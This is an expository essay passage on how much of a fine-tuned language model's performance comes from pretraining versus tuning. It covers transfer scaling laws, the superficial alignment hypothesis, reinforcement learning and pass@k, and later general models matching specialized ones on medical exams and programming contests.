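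The study doesn't include the fourth condition, training the whole network on the questions from random weights. It therefore divides credit by the order of training, and any effect that depends on both stages is credited to tuning. This makes the growth from 8 to 21 points harder to interpret. Larger networks might learn more from the questions, with or without pretraining. Or pretraining might have given them more for tuning to build on, in which case some of the growth should count toward pretraining. Training a network of each size from scratch on the questions would help distinguish these explanations.

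The "frozen" models weren't completely frozen. The researchers kept training the word embeddings at the input and a small layer that picks the answer, because the input separated the question from the sentence with a marker that was never used that way in pretraining. They did the same in the untrained condition. But embeddings make up about nine tenths of the weights in the smallest model and almost a third in the largest, so the share credited to pretraining includes quite a lot of task training.

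Griffiths and Musolesi tested this by freezing every embedding except the marker's. Pretraining then added 3.6 points in the largest model and 2.7 in the next largest, and had no significant effect in the two smaller ones. Pretraining's share of the largest model's gain over the untrained network falls from 47% to about 10% on this stricter test. The test may be too strict, since a model that can't adapt to the format may be unable to use what it has learned. But because of this result, we shouldn't treat 18.6 points as a firm measurement of pretraining's contribution.

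### Pretraining measured in task examples

All of these methods divide points on a test. Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, criticized Lewontin's examples for not clearly separating effects from measurable factors. In training, a gain of 9.5 points is an effect, and the 1,300 puzzles behind it are a factor we can count. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, found a way to express pretraining as a countable factor too, as a number of task examples.

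They trained networks of many sizes to predict the next piece of text in computer programs written in the language Python. Some networks started from random weights, and others had first been through pretraining on ordinary English text. Suppose a pretrained network reaches a certain loss after tuning on 300,000 characters of Python, and a network of the same size needs 100 million characters to reach that loss from scratch. Pretraining was then worth the difference, 99.7 million characters. Hernandez and colleagues called this amount the effective data transferred, and found that it followed a simple formula when tuning data was scarce:

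D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

Here D_T is the effective data transferred, D_F is the amount of tuning data in characters, and N is the number of weights, not counting embeddings. For pretraining on English text, the best fit was k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38.

For a network with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, the calculation is:

19,000 × 300,000^0.18 × 40,000,000^0.38 ≈ 19,000 × 9.7 × 774 ≈ 140 million characters

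That is about 475 times the tuning data. The formula is approximate, and the direct measurement for this case was closer to 1,000 times. With ten times as much tuning data, the formula gives about 215 million characters, only 72 times the tuning data. Pretraining is worth most, relative to tuning, when there are few examples of the task. As in Lewontin's argument, the value of one stage depends on how much there is of the other.

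Pretraining can even hurt performance. When Hernandez and colleagues trained their smallest networks on a lot of Python, the ones trained from scratch did better than the ones pretrained on English text. They called this ossification because the pretrained weights seemed too rigid to adapt well. They also considered whether the English text had contained enough stray Python to explain the benefits of pretraining, much as PaLM's training text contained accidental translations. To test this, they added a known amount of Python to the pretraining text and compared the improvement with what they would expect from stray code. They concluded that most of the benefit came from the English text itself.

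Effective data transferred is a good practical measure of how many extra examples we would have needed without pretraining. Measuring it requires training networks from scratch, a condition missing from the semantic-role study. But Hernandez and colleagues tested only text prediction in one programming language, and we can't use their values of k, α and β for pronoun puzzles.

Later results suggest that the values vary a lot. *How Do Electrocardiogram Models Scale?* (2026) fits the same kind of formula to models that process recordings of the heart's electrical activity. For three of its six tasks, the exponent on tuning data was between 1.78 and 2.59, compared with 0.18 for Python. An exponent above 1 means that pretraining becomes worth more relative to the tuning data as that data grows, the opposite of the pattern for Python. This presumably can't continue forever, since the network would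 eventually have all the data it could use.

Other researchers predict performance directly. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) models a language model's loss as a function of the number of pretraining steps and the amount of tuning data. *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) does something similar for image tasks and finds that the amount of pretraining data matters most, followed by model size, and that tuning data has a fairly modest effect. These findings help a developer decide what to spend more on, but they don't measure how much of an existing model's score came from each stage, because adding more of an input can have a small effect even when the model couldn't work without it.

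### Tuning's part in a single response

Tuning can contribute more to a language model's output for some inputs than for others. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) proposes a way to measure this inside the network. Most language models process text through a series of layers, each of which adds its output to a running list of numbers. At every layer of a tuned model, the method calculates what the same layer of the base model would have added, given the same input. The method counts this as the pretraining component and the rest of what the tuned layer adds as the tuning component.

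They then add up each component over all the layers, at the last position in the prompt, and compare the sizes of the totals:

TuCo = size of tuning total / (size of pretraining total + size of tuning total)

If the pretraining total has a size of 90 and the tuning total has a size of 10, the tuning contribution, or TuCo, is 0.1.

Nuti and colleagues tested TuCo by comparing conversations with random web text. Much of a chat assistant's tuning uses conversations, so tuning should contribute more when the input is a conversation. In eight of the nine models, a randomly chosen conversation had a higher TuCo than a randomly chosen web excerpt at least 89% of the time. In the ninth, the figure was only 63%. Strengthening or weakening the tuning component also changed the models' answers. Choosing the best strength for each subject raised average scores on a broad knowledge test by 1 to 3 points.

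Measurements inside a model can detect effects that its output doesn't show. In one experiment, the prompt contained more and more examples of a model refusing requests, followed by a harmless question. As the number of examples grew, the final internal states of the base and tuned models at first became more alike, but TuCo rose. Tuning apparently had more effect within the network even though the next word no longer changed.

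TuCo measures the size of the tuning component, which can differ from its importance. If the base model is almost evenly divided between "trophy" and "suitcase", a tiny tuning component could change a wrong answer into a right one, while a much larger component might only make the answer more polite. After the first layer, the input to each layer already includes changes due to tuning, and TuCo counts whatever the base model's layer would do with those changes as pretraining, though some of this joint effect could reasonably be counted as tuning. The method also needs the weights of both models, which companies seldom release for their best systems.

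### Shares and the narrow or general label

Even if everyone agreed on how to divide the credit, we couldn't use the shares to classify a system as narrow or general, because they don't measure how broad each stage was. A heart-recording model may get most of its accuracy from pretraining, but if it learned only from heart recordings, both stages were narrow. Fine-tuning can also be broad. A chat assistant might get much of its ability from post-training on thousands of different tasks, and it would be odd to call it narrow for that reason.

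The missing score would be more useful for testing the old belief about AI-complete tasks than any share of credit calculated from it. If a BERT-large trained only on the puzzles also reached 71.4%, broad pretraining would have been unnecessary for that result, even though the Shapley value would still give pretraining 5.95 points. If it stayed at 50%, we would know that this network needed pretraining when it had only 1,300 puzzles. It might still reach 71.4% without pretraining if it had a million puzzles, and a measure like effective data transferred could be used to estimate roughly how many it would need. A number that large would be good evidence that pretraining was needed in practice, since experts could write only a few pairs an hour, but it wouldn't show that the task required a general system in principle.

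## Does tuning add ability or bring out what is already there?

A fine-tuned model that solves a task may have learned how during tuning, or it may have learned most of what it needed in pretraining and only started to use it after tuning. In the second case, its success depends on pretraining, which is broad, even if the finished system does just one job. Experiments support the second explanation fairly well for style and everyday knowledge. The evidence for mathematics is more mixed and depends on how high a score is required and how many attempts the model gets.

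### A thousand examples

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model acquires nearly all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment, the later training that makes it respond the way users want, only teaches it what form its answers should take. If that is right, a small number of good examples should be enough for alignment.

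"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested whether tuning mainly brings out abilities a model already has. The researchers tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion weights on 1,000 prompts and responses. Most came from question-and-answer forums and how-to articles, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. Crowd workers then compared the tuned model, LIMA, with commercial assistants on 300 new prompts. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 58% against Google's Bard, and 65% against DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. LIMA also did better than the same base model tuned on 52,000 examples. The 1,000 examples included no conversations, but LIMA could still hold one, and adding 30 sample conversations made it much better at doing so.

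LIMA's fine-tuning examples contain about 750,000 tokens, far too few to teach the model the geography, history and cooking it needed for the test prompts, so it must have learned most of that in pretraining. But the crowd workers chose the response they preferred, and people can prefer a well-presented answer that is wrong.

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, showed how large this effect can be. They tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics word problems from the GSM8K dataset. They had GPT-4o pick the better response to each test problem, and it chose the LIMA copy 84% of the time and the mathematics copy less than 1% of the time. However, the LIMA copy got only 14.7% of the problems right, while the mathematics copy got 46.5% right.

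### Thirteen numbers, or none

Other evidence for the hypothesis comes from how little of a network needs to change. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7.6 billion weights, to do school mathematics by adjusting only 13 numbers. At 16 bits each, these take up 26 bytes.

The usual way to tune cheaply is LoRA, which freezes the network and trains small matrices that it adds to the frozen ones. Even at its smallest setting, LoRA trains about 3 million numbers in an 8-billion-weight model. Morris and colleagues replaced each weight matrix W with:

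W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V are computed from W and stay fixed, and each P is a fixed random matrix. Training changes only the v's, which many layers can share. The v's therefore set how far the whole network moves in a few directions that were not chosen for the task.

Reinforcement learning that adjusted only 13 numbers brought a model to 91% on GSM8K. The size of the improvement is uncertain because Morris and colleagues give the model's score before this training as 76% in one place and 88.2%, taken from an earlier study, in another. The results on a wider set of mathematics tests are more convincing. Adjusting 13 numbers raised the average score over six tests from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from adjusting all 7.6 billion weights, which raised it to 55.2%.

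Twenty-six bytes can't hold much mathematics, so the model must have had nearly all of the relevant knowledge before this training. Morris and colleagues suggest that the training may mostly have changed the model's style, for example by making it write longer solutions. But the model had already been instruction-tuned, so some of its knowledge may have come from earlier post-training. Qwen models may also have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models needed roughly ten times as many trained parameters to reach the same performance.

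The kind of tuning mattered too. When the same model learned by copying worked solutions, it reached only 83% with 13 tuned numbers. Copying requires a network to fit every word of each solution, including words that make no difference to the answer. In reinforcement learning, the only new information about the task is whether each attempt was right, which is at most one bit per attempt.

Urial, a prompting method from 2023, can make a base model behave much like an assistant without changing any weights. It puts a description of the job and a few well-styled answers in front of the user's question. For the 13-billion-weight Llama 2, it lowered a toxicity score from 0.85 to zero, the same as full post-training did. GPT-3 similarly scored 88.3% on the Winograd schemas, though its developers did not tune it for pronoun puzzles.

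### The shortest program that reaches a score

It is hard to compare the amount of tuning in 1,000 examples, 13 numbers and a long prompt. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, compared them by treating each as a computer program and measuring its length in bits.

They define a task T as a collection of possible inputs, how likely each one is, and a rule for scoring the outputs. For school mathematics, the inputs are word problems, and an output scores 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. After choosing a target score δ, such as 90%, they define the complexity of the task as:

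C(T_δ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T

A program that always answers "12" is very short but would get few problems right. To get 90% right, a program without a language model would need to handle English grammar, plan a calculation and know facts such as the number of days in a week, so it would presumably be very long. The next step is to let the program use a model's weights, θ, without counting them toward its length:

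C(T_δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ

If the second length is much smaller than the first, the model contains a lot of information about the task. The superficial alignment hypothesis then becomes the claim that a short program is enough for many complex tasks once we have a pretrained model.

In the experiments, a program is a Python script together with any data or trained weights it needs. Standard software libraries don't count toward its length. Some programs contain a prompt, others contain training examples and tune the model on them before answering, and others contain a small set of trained weights to add to the network. Vergara-Browne and colleagues used the model itself to compress the prompts and examples. A word that the model gives a probability of 1/2 takes one bit, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 takes ten. Text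 that the model already predicts well therefore adds little to the program's length.

These measurements can only give upper bounds. If a program of 4,358 bits reaches the target, the complexity is at most 4,358 bits. To prove that it is exactly 4,358, we would have to show that no shorter program reaches the target. There are more than 10^1300 shorter programs, some of them would run forever, and no general method can identify all of those.

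Even so, the bounds are low. Before any adaptation, the three models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. The largest, Olmo3-32B, reached 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes. On English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 BLEU. The scripts for the prompting methods alone take up 3,704 bits, so if these two programs used prompts, as the shortest ones usually did, the prompts added only 654 and 288 bits.

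It was unclear whether ALMA, the LLaMA-2 model tuned on about 58,000 sentence pairs, learned to translate from those pairs or could largely do so already. The translation result helps with this question because a network can't learn French from a few hundred bits, so Olmo3-7B must have been able to translate reasonably well after pretraining. It may still have learned this from translated sentences in its pretraining text, as PaLM partly did. The Olmo developers publish their training data, so someone could check this.

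### From random weights

Vergara-Browne and colleagues also applied their methods to networks with random weights. The best score they could get from a random Olmo3-7B on GSM8K was 1.1%, compared with 67.6% after pretraining. On a test of following precise instructions, such as "use only lowercase", the two scores were 26.6% and 68.5%.

This is close to the experiment that nobody has published for BERT and the pronoun puzzles, and it suggests that pretraining was essential for school mathematics. The training set had 395,000 examples, so a lack of task data was probably not the only problem. However, the researchers used learning rates typical of fine-tuning, some of which are very low for a network that starts from random weights. A team trying to train a good mathematics network from scratch would probably beat 1.1%, but seems very unlikely to get near 67.6% with the same data.

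Post-training raised the best scores further and made them much easier to reach. SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion weights, went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best score, while programs longer than 10,000 bits made little difference to the post-trained model's score.

The developers of both models included training data for GSM8K and for the instruction test in post-training, so the results do not establish that post-training makes existing knowledge easier to use. Post-training also used a lot of text, about 180 gigabytes for the Olmo3 family, though this is small compared with the 23.7 terabytes used to pretrain Olmo3-7B. The low bit counts for post-trained models measure what a user still has to add after this training.

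### What more examples and deeper changes add

Raghavendra and colleagues think the hypothesis is at best an oversimplification. They tuned base models from the Llama and Mistral families on up to 10,000 examples of mathematics, coding, instruction following, and questions that take two steps to answer. Scores followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in examples multiplied the score by about the same factor. Larger models often gained more from extra examples than smaller ones did.

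They also had GPT-4o sort the mistakes by type. Formatting mistakes mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning mistakes kept falling with 1,000 examples and with the full training set. To check that the models weren't just recalling test questions, the researchers tried a newer set of math problems and found a similar trend.

Another of their experiments used 100 news events from after the cutoff date of Llama 3 8B's training data, so the pretraining text could not have included them. The base model answered 8% of direct questions about these events correctly, and 65% after tuning on them. On questions that required combining an event with another fact, such as the name of a singer's father, accuracy rose from 12% to 37%. A copy that had first been tuned on two-step questions about other subjects reached 55%. Tuning can therefore add facts, and tuning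 on one set of questions can help a model use facts it learns later. But Yang (2026), in *Continually Self-Improving AI*, describes learning from small, specialized collections of text after pretraining as very data-inefficient.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of post-training is superficial. They defined superficial knowledge as whatever a model can gain by changing only its output layer, which turns the network's final internal state into a probability for each possible next word. They trained only that layer of a Llama 2 base model to imitate the post-trained chat version. The table compares the result with other light methods on GSM8K and a test of truthfulness.

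| Version of Llama 2 | 7B, mathematics | 7B, truthfulness | 13B, mathematics | 13B, truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.7% | 34% | 6.6% | 23% |
| Urial prompt only | 4.9% | 41% | 17.7% | 50% |
| Tuned on the 1,000 LIMA examples | 5.8% | 42% | 11.4% | 51% |
| New output layer only | 14.0% | 66% | 22.6% | 55% |
| Full post-training | 23.0% | 68% | 32.4% | 71% |

Chen and colleagues calculated that the output layer alone recovered an average of 58% of the improvement in mathematics and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness. It also removed all the toxic and unsafe responses that full post-training removed.

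In one example, a problem asked for the total cost of some pastries. The base model added up three prices without multiplying them by the quantities. With the new output layer, it set out the steps and got the right subtotals of $204, $160 and $330, but then gave their sum as $894. The chat model gave the right total, $694. Setting out the steps, which is partly a matter of style, got the model as far as the subtotals, but adding them correctly apparently needed a change deeper in the network.

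### Whether the target score answers the critics

Vergara-Browne and colleagues respond that both criticisms depend on leaving "superficial" undefined. If a model improves as it sees more examples, that doesn't show it lacked the ability at first, because a higher score may simply require more information. We have to choose a target score before we can ask how much tuning it takes to reach it. They also see no reason to count only changes to the output layer as superficial. In their tests on Olmo3-7B, changing only that layer produced longer and less accurate programs than the alternatives did.

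The second reply is convincing, because a prompt affects the calculations in every layer and it would be odd to call a prompt deep for that reason. Fixing the target score is also fair, but it means the hypothesis can be true at one score and false at another. For example, Olmo3-32B needed at most 4,358 bits to reach 72.2% on GSM8K. Its best short program for 78.4% was about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as long, and much longer programs scored only slightly higher.

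Such comparisons are less certain because the program lengths are upper bounds. The pretrained SmolLM3 reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of 5 × 10¹⁰ bits, the size of a complete new set of weights. But the whole training set compresses to about 3 × 10⁷ bits, so a program that stored the examples and repeated the training should produce the same weights with over a thousand times fewer bits.

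A more basic problem with treating a short program as proof that a model already had an ability is that a short program can run for a long time. AlphaZero became very good at Go by playing against itself, so a fairly short program containing the rules and the training procedure could do the same, given enough computing power. Measured by program length, Go is therefore a simple task even without a pretrained model. But it would be misleading to say that a network with random weights already knew how to play and self-play only brought this out.

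That is why the definition of the hypothesis applies only to tasks that are complex without the model. Nobody has a good way to measure that complexity. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that they can't estimate C(T_δ), so they can't calculate how much information a model contains about a task. It seems safe to assume that C(T_δ) is large for translation and school mathematics, because both require a lot of vocabulary and everyday knowledge, but it might not be for a game or a logic puzzle.

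### Many attempts at the same problem

Reinforcement learning is harder to fit into the hypothesis than tuning on examples, because the model learns from the scores of its own attempts instead of copying solutions. AlphaZero discovered new strategies through reinforcement learning, so many researchers expected language models to discover new ways of reasoning too.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is:

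pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The trained models beat their base models with one attempt per problem, sometimes by a wide margin, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva test, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each. Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in programming and in problems with diagrams.

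Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score when it gets one attempt per problem but lower it when it gets many. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model has a 1% chance of solving each. Training raises the chance to 90% for one problem but lowers it to zero for the other. With one attempt per problem, the average score rises from 1% to 45%. With 256 attempts per problem, and only one success needed, the base model would score about 92% and the trained model only about 50%.

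With so many attempts, a model could solve some problems by luck. On AIME, an American mathematics competition, every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved. Leaving out one ambiguous case, five of the six had at least one properly reasoned solution. The pattern was the same in programming, where a wrong solution is very unlikely to pass all the tests by chance.

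They also found that the base model gave fairly high probabilities to solutions written by the trained model. They concluded that current reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already produce but doesn't add new kinds of reasoning. The probability comparison used only two problems, so this conclusion depends mainly on the pass@k curves.

Tuning on another model's solutions had a different effect. DeepSeek had trained a small Qwen model on long solutions from its much stronger R1 model. The tuned model beat its base model at every number of attempts that Yue and colleagues tried. Later training can evidently widen the range of problems a model solves, at least when the examples come from a model that can already solve them.

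### When reinforcement learning adds something

Other researchers disagree that reinforcement learning is so limited. ProRL (2025) reported new abilities after much longer training, including large gains on artificial reasoning puzzles that the base models did badly on. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compared several trained models with their base models, allowing a limited number of attempts at each problem. Overall, more problems were solved only by the base model than only by the trained model. But the trained models did solve some problems that their base models hadn't, so it would be too strong to say that a trained model can never solve anything its base model couldn't.

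This question is hard to answer partly because researchers seldom know what a base model was trained on. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by controlling all of the training data. They generated arithmetic word problems of known difficulty and pretrained small, 100-million-weight networks on problems that needed 2 to 10 operations. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on problems from different ranges of difficulty, and gave each model 128 attempts. An answer counted only if every step was right, which almost rules out lucky guesses.

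On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised the one-attempt score but never the 128-attempt score, which matches what Yue and colleagues found. On harder problems, the result depended on the reinforcement learning problems. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, just beyond the pretraining range, raised the 128-attempt score on those problems and on problems with 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. The largest gain was 42 percentage points.

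Pretraining still limited what reinforcement learning could do. In another experiment, the networks had to apply learned skills in a new setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. If no more than 0.1% of the pretraining data came from the new setting, reinforcement learning did not carry the skills over. With 1%, it worked on problems with up to 20 operations, even though the pretraining examples from that setting were all very simple. Reinforcement learning could combine simple skills into longer solutions, but only if the networks had already learned those skills in pretraining.

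This largely reconciles the earlier results. Popular mathematics tests probably resemble a lot of pretraining text, so reinforcement learning has little to add at 128 attempts. It has more to add on artificial puzzles. But these networks were tiny and were pretrained only on arithmetic problems. The experiment separates early training from late training but doesn't compare broad training with narrow training.

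Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain why practice that is too hard doesn't help. In a common method called GRPO, each attempt i gets a score that determines whether training makes it more or less likely:

score of attempt i = (reward of attempt i − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25. The right attempts score about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, so training favors the right ones. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

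Cai and colleagues got around this by using worked solutions from a teacher. They gave each model 256 attempts at every training problem to find the ones it rarely or never solved. They picked 20 of these, tuned the model on the teacher's solutions, and then used ordinary reinforcement learning. They did this three times. Averaged over five models and three mathematics tests, ordinary reinforcement learning alone lowered the 256-attempt score by 0.5 points, while their method raised it by 9.8.

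A few dozen worked solutions are far too few to teach a model much mathematics, so most of the knowledge was probably there already. But after tuning, the models could solve problems they had failed in 256 attempts, so "bringing out" seems too weak a description. At least three of the five starting models had already been through post-training, so the experiment measures what a further round can add. All the models in these studies are much smaller than the leading ones, and developers now use far more reinforcement learning than most of these experiments did.

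### How many attempts should count?

The right number of attempts depends partly on whether there is a way to recognize a success. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a base model 256 times and keep whichever program passes. Even a 1% chance of success per attempt is then useful, and the base model and the tests together make a fairly reliable system. This is harder with translation, because automatic judges are poor at picking the best version.

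Giving a model many attempts at a pronoun puzzle wouldn't show whether it can solve the puzzle. There are only two possible answers, so a model that guesses at random has a 99.9% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts. Researchers therefore have to use the score from one attempt, which is the score most likely to improve after tuning, whether or not the model has learned anything new about the world.

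### What it takes to have an ability

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for a model to have an ability. In *What Is It for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed at the task if it tried. They adapt this from an old idea about people, that a French speaker who is asleep can still speak French because they would succeed if they woke up and tried.

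On this account, a base model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts lacks the ability to solve it, because it doesn't do so reliably. Reinforcement learning that raises its success rate to 90% therefore gives it a new ability. Yue and colleagues could still be right that the trained model uses no new kind of reasoning, just as a tennis player can go from landing one serve in a hundred to landing nine in ten without inventing a new stroke.

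It is less clear what "trying" means for a neural network. If a base model continues a mathematics problem with more problems, as if it were writing a worksheet, its failure to answer is weak evidence about its mathematical ability. A prompt that gets it to answer seems like a fair way to make it "try", and so does a small amount of tuning on the answer format.

Extensive tuning is different, because someone who could learn French in a two-year course can't speak French now. If any amount of tuning counted as bringing out an ability the model already has, almost every network would have almost every ability. The bit counts suggest a rough limit. Giving a model a few hundred bits of prompt is more like waking a sleeping French speaker, while tuning it on millions of bits of examples is more like the course. The boundary isn't sharp, just as it's hard to say whether a rusty French speaker who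 needs a week of practice can speak French now.

The pronoun puzzles fall in this middle region. Even after tuning, BERT-large scored only 71.4%, which is hardly reliable when guessing gets 50%, so BERT arguably never had the ability. RoBERTa became much more reliable, but only after training on 41,000 puzzles. ALBERT's quick early improvement in the tests by Elazar and colleagues looks more like tuning bringing out an ability it already had. The most likely explanation is that pretraining supplied most of the facts and tuning taught the models to compare the two nouns reliably.

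If that is right, these systems are closer to general than their single use suggests, at least judging by how they acquired the ability. But tuning doesn't always bring out something broad. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained had learned only arithmetic, so to classify a system, we also need to know what else its base model could do with similarly light tuning. Olmo3-7B had a broad range of abilities before any post-training. It could do school mathematics, translate into French and follow detailed instructions, each with at most a few megabytes of additional information.

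## Do later successes without task-specific tuning settle the earlier cases?

GPT-3 came close to the best tuned score on the Winograd sentences without any tuning on pronoun puzzles, and general language models now lead in translation. If a general model can do a task without special training, the tuned model that did it first may also have relied on general ability, and its tuning may hardly have mattered. Many mixed cases would then count as general, but this inference works only if both models did the task in the same way and the later one really had no special training.

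### Two routes to the same score

A later success shows that general ability can be enough for a task, but not that every earlier system used it. Microsoft's 2018 translator, for example, had no broad pretraining to rely on, and the later success of general models doesn't change that. Similarly, a chess computer from the 1990s would not become a general system because a language model later played as well as it did.

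Very different methods have also reached similar scores on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. In each puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, mentions that a large collection of small programs from a public contest had together scored 81% on another hidden set of puzzles. Brute-force search had reached up to 50% years earlier, while GPT-4o scored only 5%. Someone who saw only the scores might think o3 and the contest programs had similar abilities.

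Psychologists who study animals have long dealt with this problem. *Animal-AI* is a set of tests for AI systems based on their experiments. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019) explains that researchers have to interpret an animal's success in light of its evolutionary history, its previous training and its familiarity with the equipment. They also have to rule out ways the animal could have passed without the skill they meant to test.

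A later model's success is better evidence about an earlier model when the two were pretrained in similar ways. RoBERTa and GPT-3 both learned by predicting words in a lot of ordinary text, so they may well have used some of the same knowledge to solve pronoun puzzles. But GPT-3 is far larger, and it could have learned things in pretraining that RoBERTa learned only from the puzzles it was fine-tuned on.

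### Medical exams

In 2023, many researchers assumed that a general model would need medical training to match a specialized medical model. The leading medical model was Med-PaLM 2, which Google made by tuning its general model PaLM 2. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five worked examples in the prompt.

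Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, raised GPT-4's score to 90.2% without changing its weights. Their method, Medprompt, first had GPT-4 answer training questions and explain its reasoning, and kept only the explanations that led to the right answer. For each test question, it then added the five most similar training questions and their explanations to the prompt. GPT-4 answered five times, with the options in a different order each time, and Medprompt used the most common answer.

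Medprompt involved no tuning, but it used the task's training set, so GPT-4 wasn't working from general knowledge alone. The training set doesn't seem to explain most of the result. GPT-4 scored 86.9%, slightly more than Med-PaLM 2, with only one attempt and a prompt that used the same five examples for every question and included explanations GPT-4 had written itself. The method also worked outside medicine. It raised GPT-4's scores by an average of 7.3 points on other exams, mostly in nonmedical subjects such as law and accounting, compared with 7.1 points on the medical tests.

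Nori and colleagues couldn't rule out that GPT-4 had seen some of the questions in training. They found no sign of memorization when they tested for it, and GPT-4 did about as well on exam questions behind a paywall.

The comparison is good evidence that a model could pass this exam without medical tuning. It is much weaker evidence about Med-PaLM 2, because GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are different models with different training data. PaLM 2 might have had most of the medical knowledge before Google tuned it, or it might have gained much of it during the tuning. Testing PaLM 2 with Medprompt before the medical tuning would have helped settle this.

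### Programming contests

OpenAI made a similar comparison with its own models in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It started with o1, a general model that learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI then gave o1 more reinforcement learning on programming problems and built a procedure around it for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a contest for school students. It called the result o1-ioi.

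The procedure took a lot of human design. It split each contest problem into parts and had the model write 10,000 programs for each part. It ran the programs on test inputs that the model had also written, grouped the programs that gave the same outputs, and ranked the groups to choose up to 50 programs to submit. In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 out of 600, close to the middle of the field. Submitting 50 programs chosen at random would have scored 156 on average.

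o3 later scored 395.64 on the same problems, above the gold medal threshold of about 360. It wrote about 1,000 programs for each whole problem, and the researchers simply submitted the 50 on which it had spent the most computation. OpenAI also estimated the ratings that its models would have earned in contests on the website CodeForces.

| System | Special preparation for contests | CodeForces rating |
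|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None reported | 808 |
| o1 | None reported | 1673 |
| o1-ioi, model alone | More reinforcement learning on programming | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, full system | The same, plus the hand-built procedure | 2214 |
| o3, early version | More reinforcement learning, no hand-built procedure | 2724 |

o3 had learned to do part of the procedure's job itself. When it couldn't easily check a program, it often wrote a second one that was slow but simple, and compared their outputs. This is a good example of a general method replacing human design. But o3 wasn't untuned, because it had even more reinforcement learning than o1-ioi. Programming problems are an obvious choice for this kind of training, since a computer can check the answers.

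The best evidence about o1-ioi comes from o1, the same model before it received extra programming training. o1 already had a rating of 1673. The extra training added 134 points, and a hand-built procedure for choosing answers added another 407. Much of the system's strength therefore came from a general model, and most of the rest came from the hand-built procedure. o3's rating is higher than all of these, but it doesn't show how much each part contributed to o1-ioi's rating.

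### A specialist that beat every contestant

Specialized systems can still be very strong. In August 2026, a system from NVIDIA attempted the new IOI problems during the contest, under the same time and submission limits as the students. It scored 535.4 out of 600, compared with 498.27 for the best human contestant. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team tuned one of NVIDIA's general models, Nemotron-3-Ultra, on solutions to past contest problems. The team combined it with a procedure that submitted ten programs at a time and used their scores to write better ones.

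With only one attempt at each problem on the 2025 contest, GLM-5.2, a general Chinese model, earned 66.0% of the points on average, while Nemotron-3-Ultra earned 45.5% before tuning and 59.4% after it. The tuned Nemotron had also learned from GLM-5.2, which wrote the solutions NVIDIA used for tuning. The researchers didn't run GLM-5.2 on the 2026 problems with the same procedure, so we don't know if the tuned Nemotron would have beaten it.

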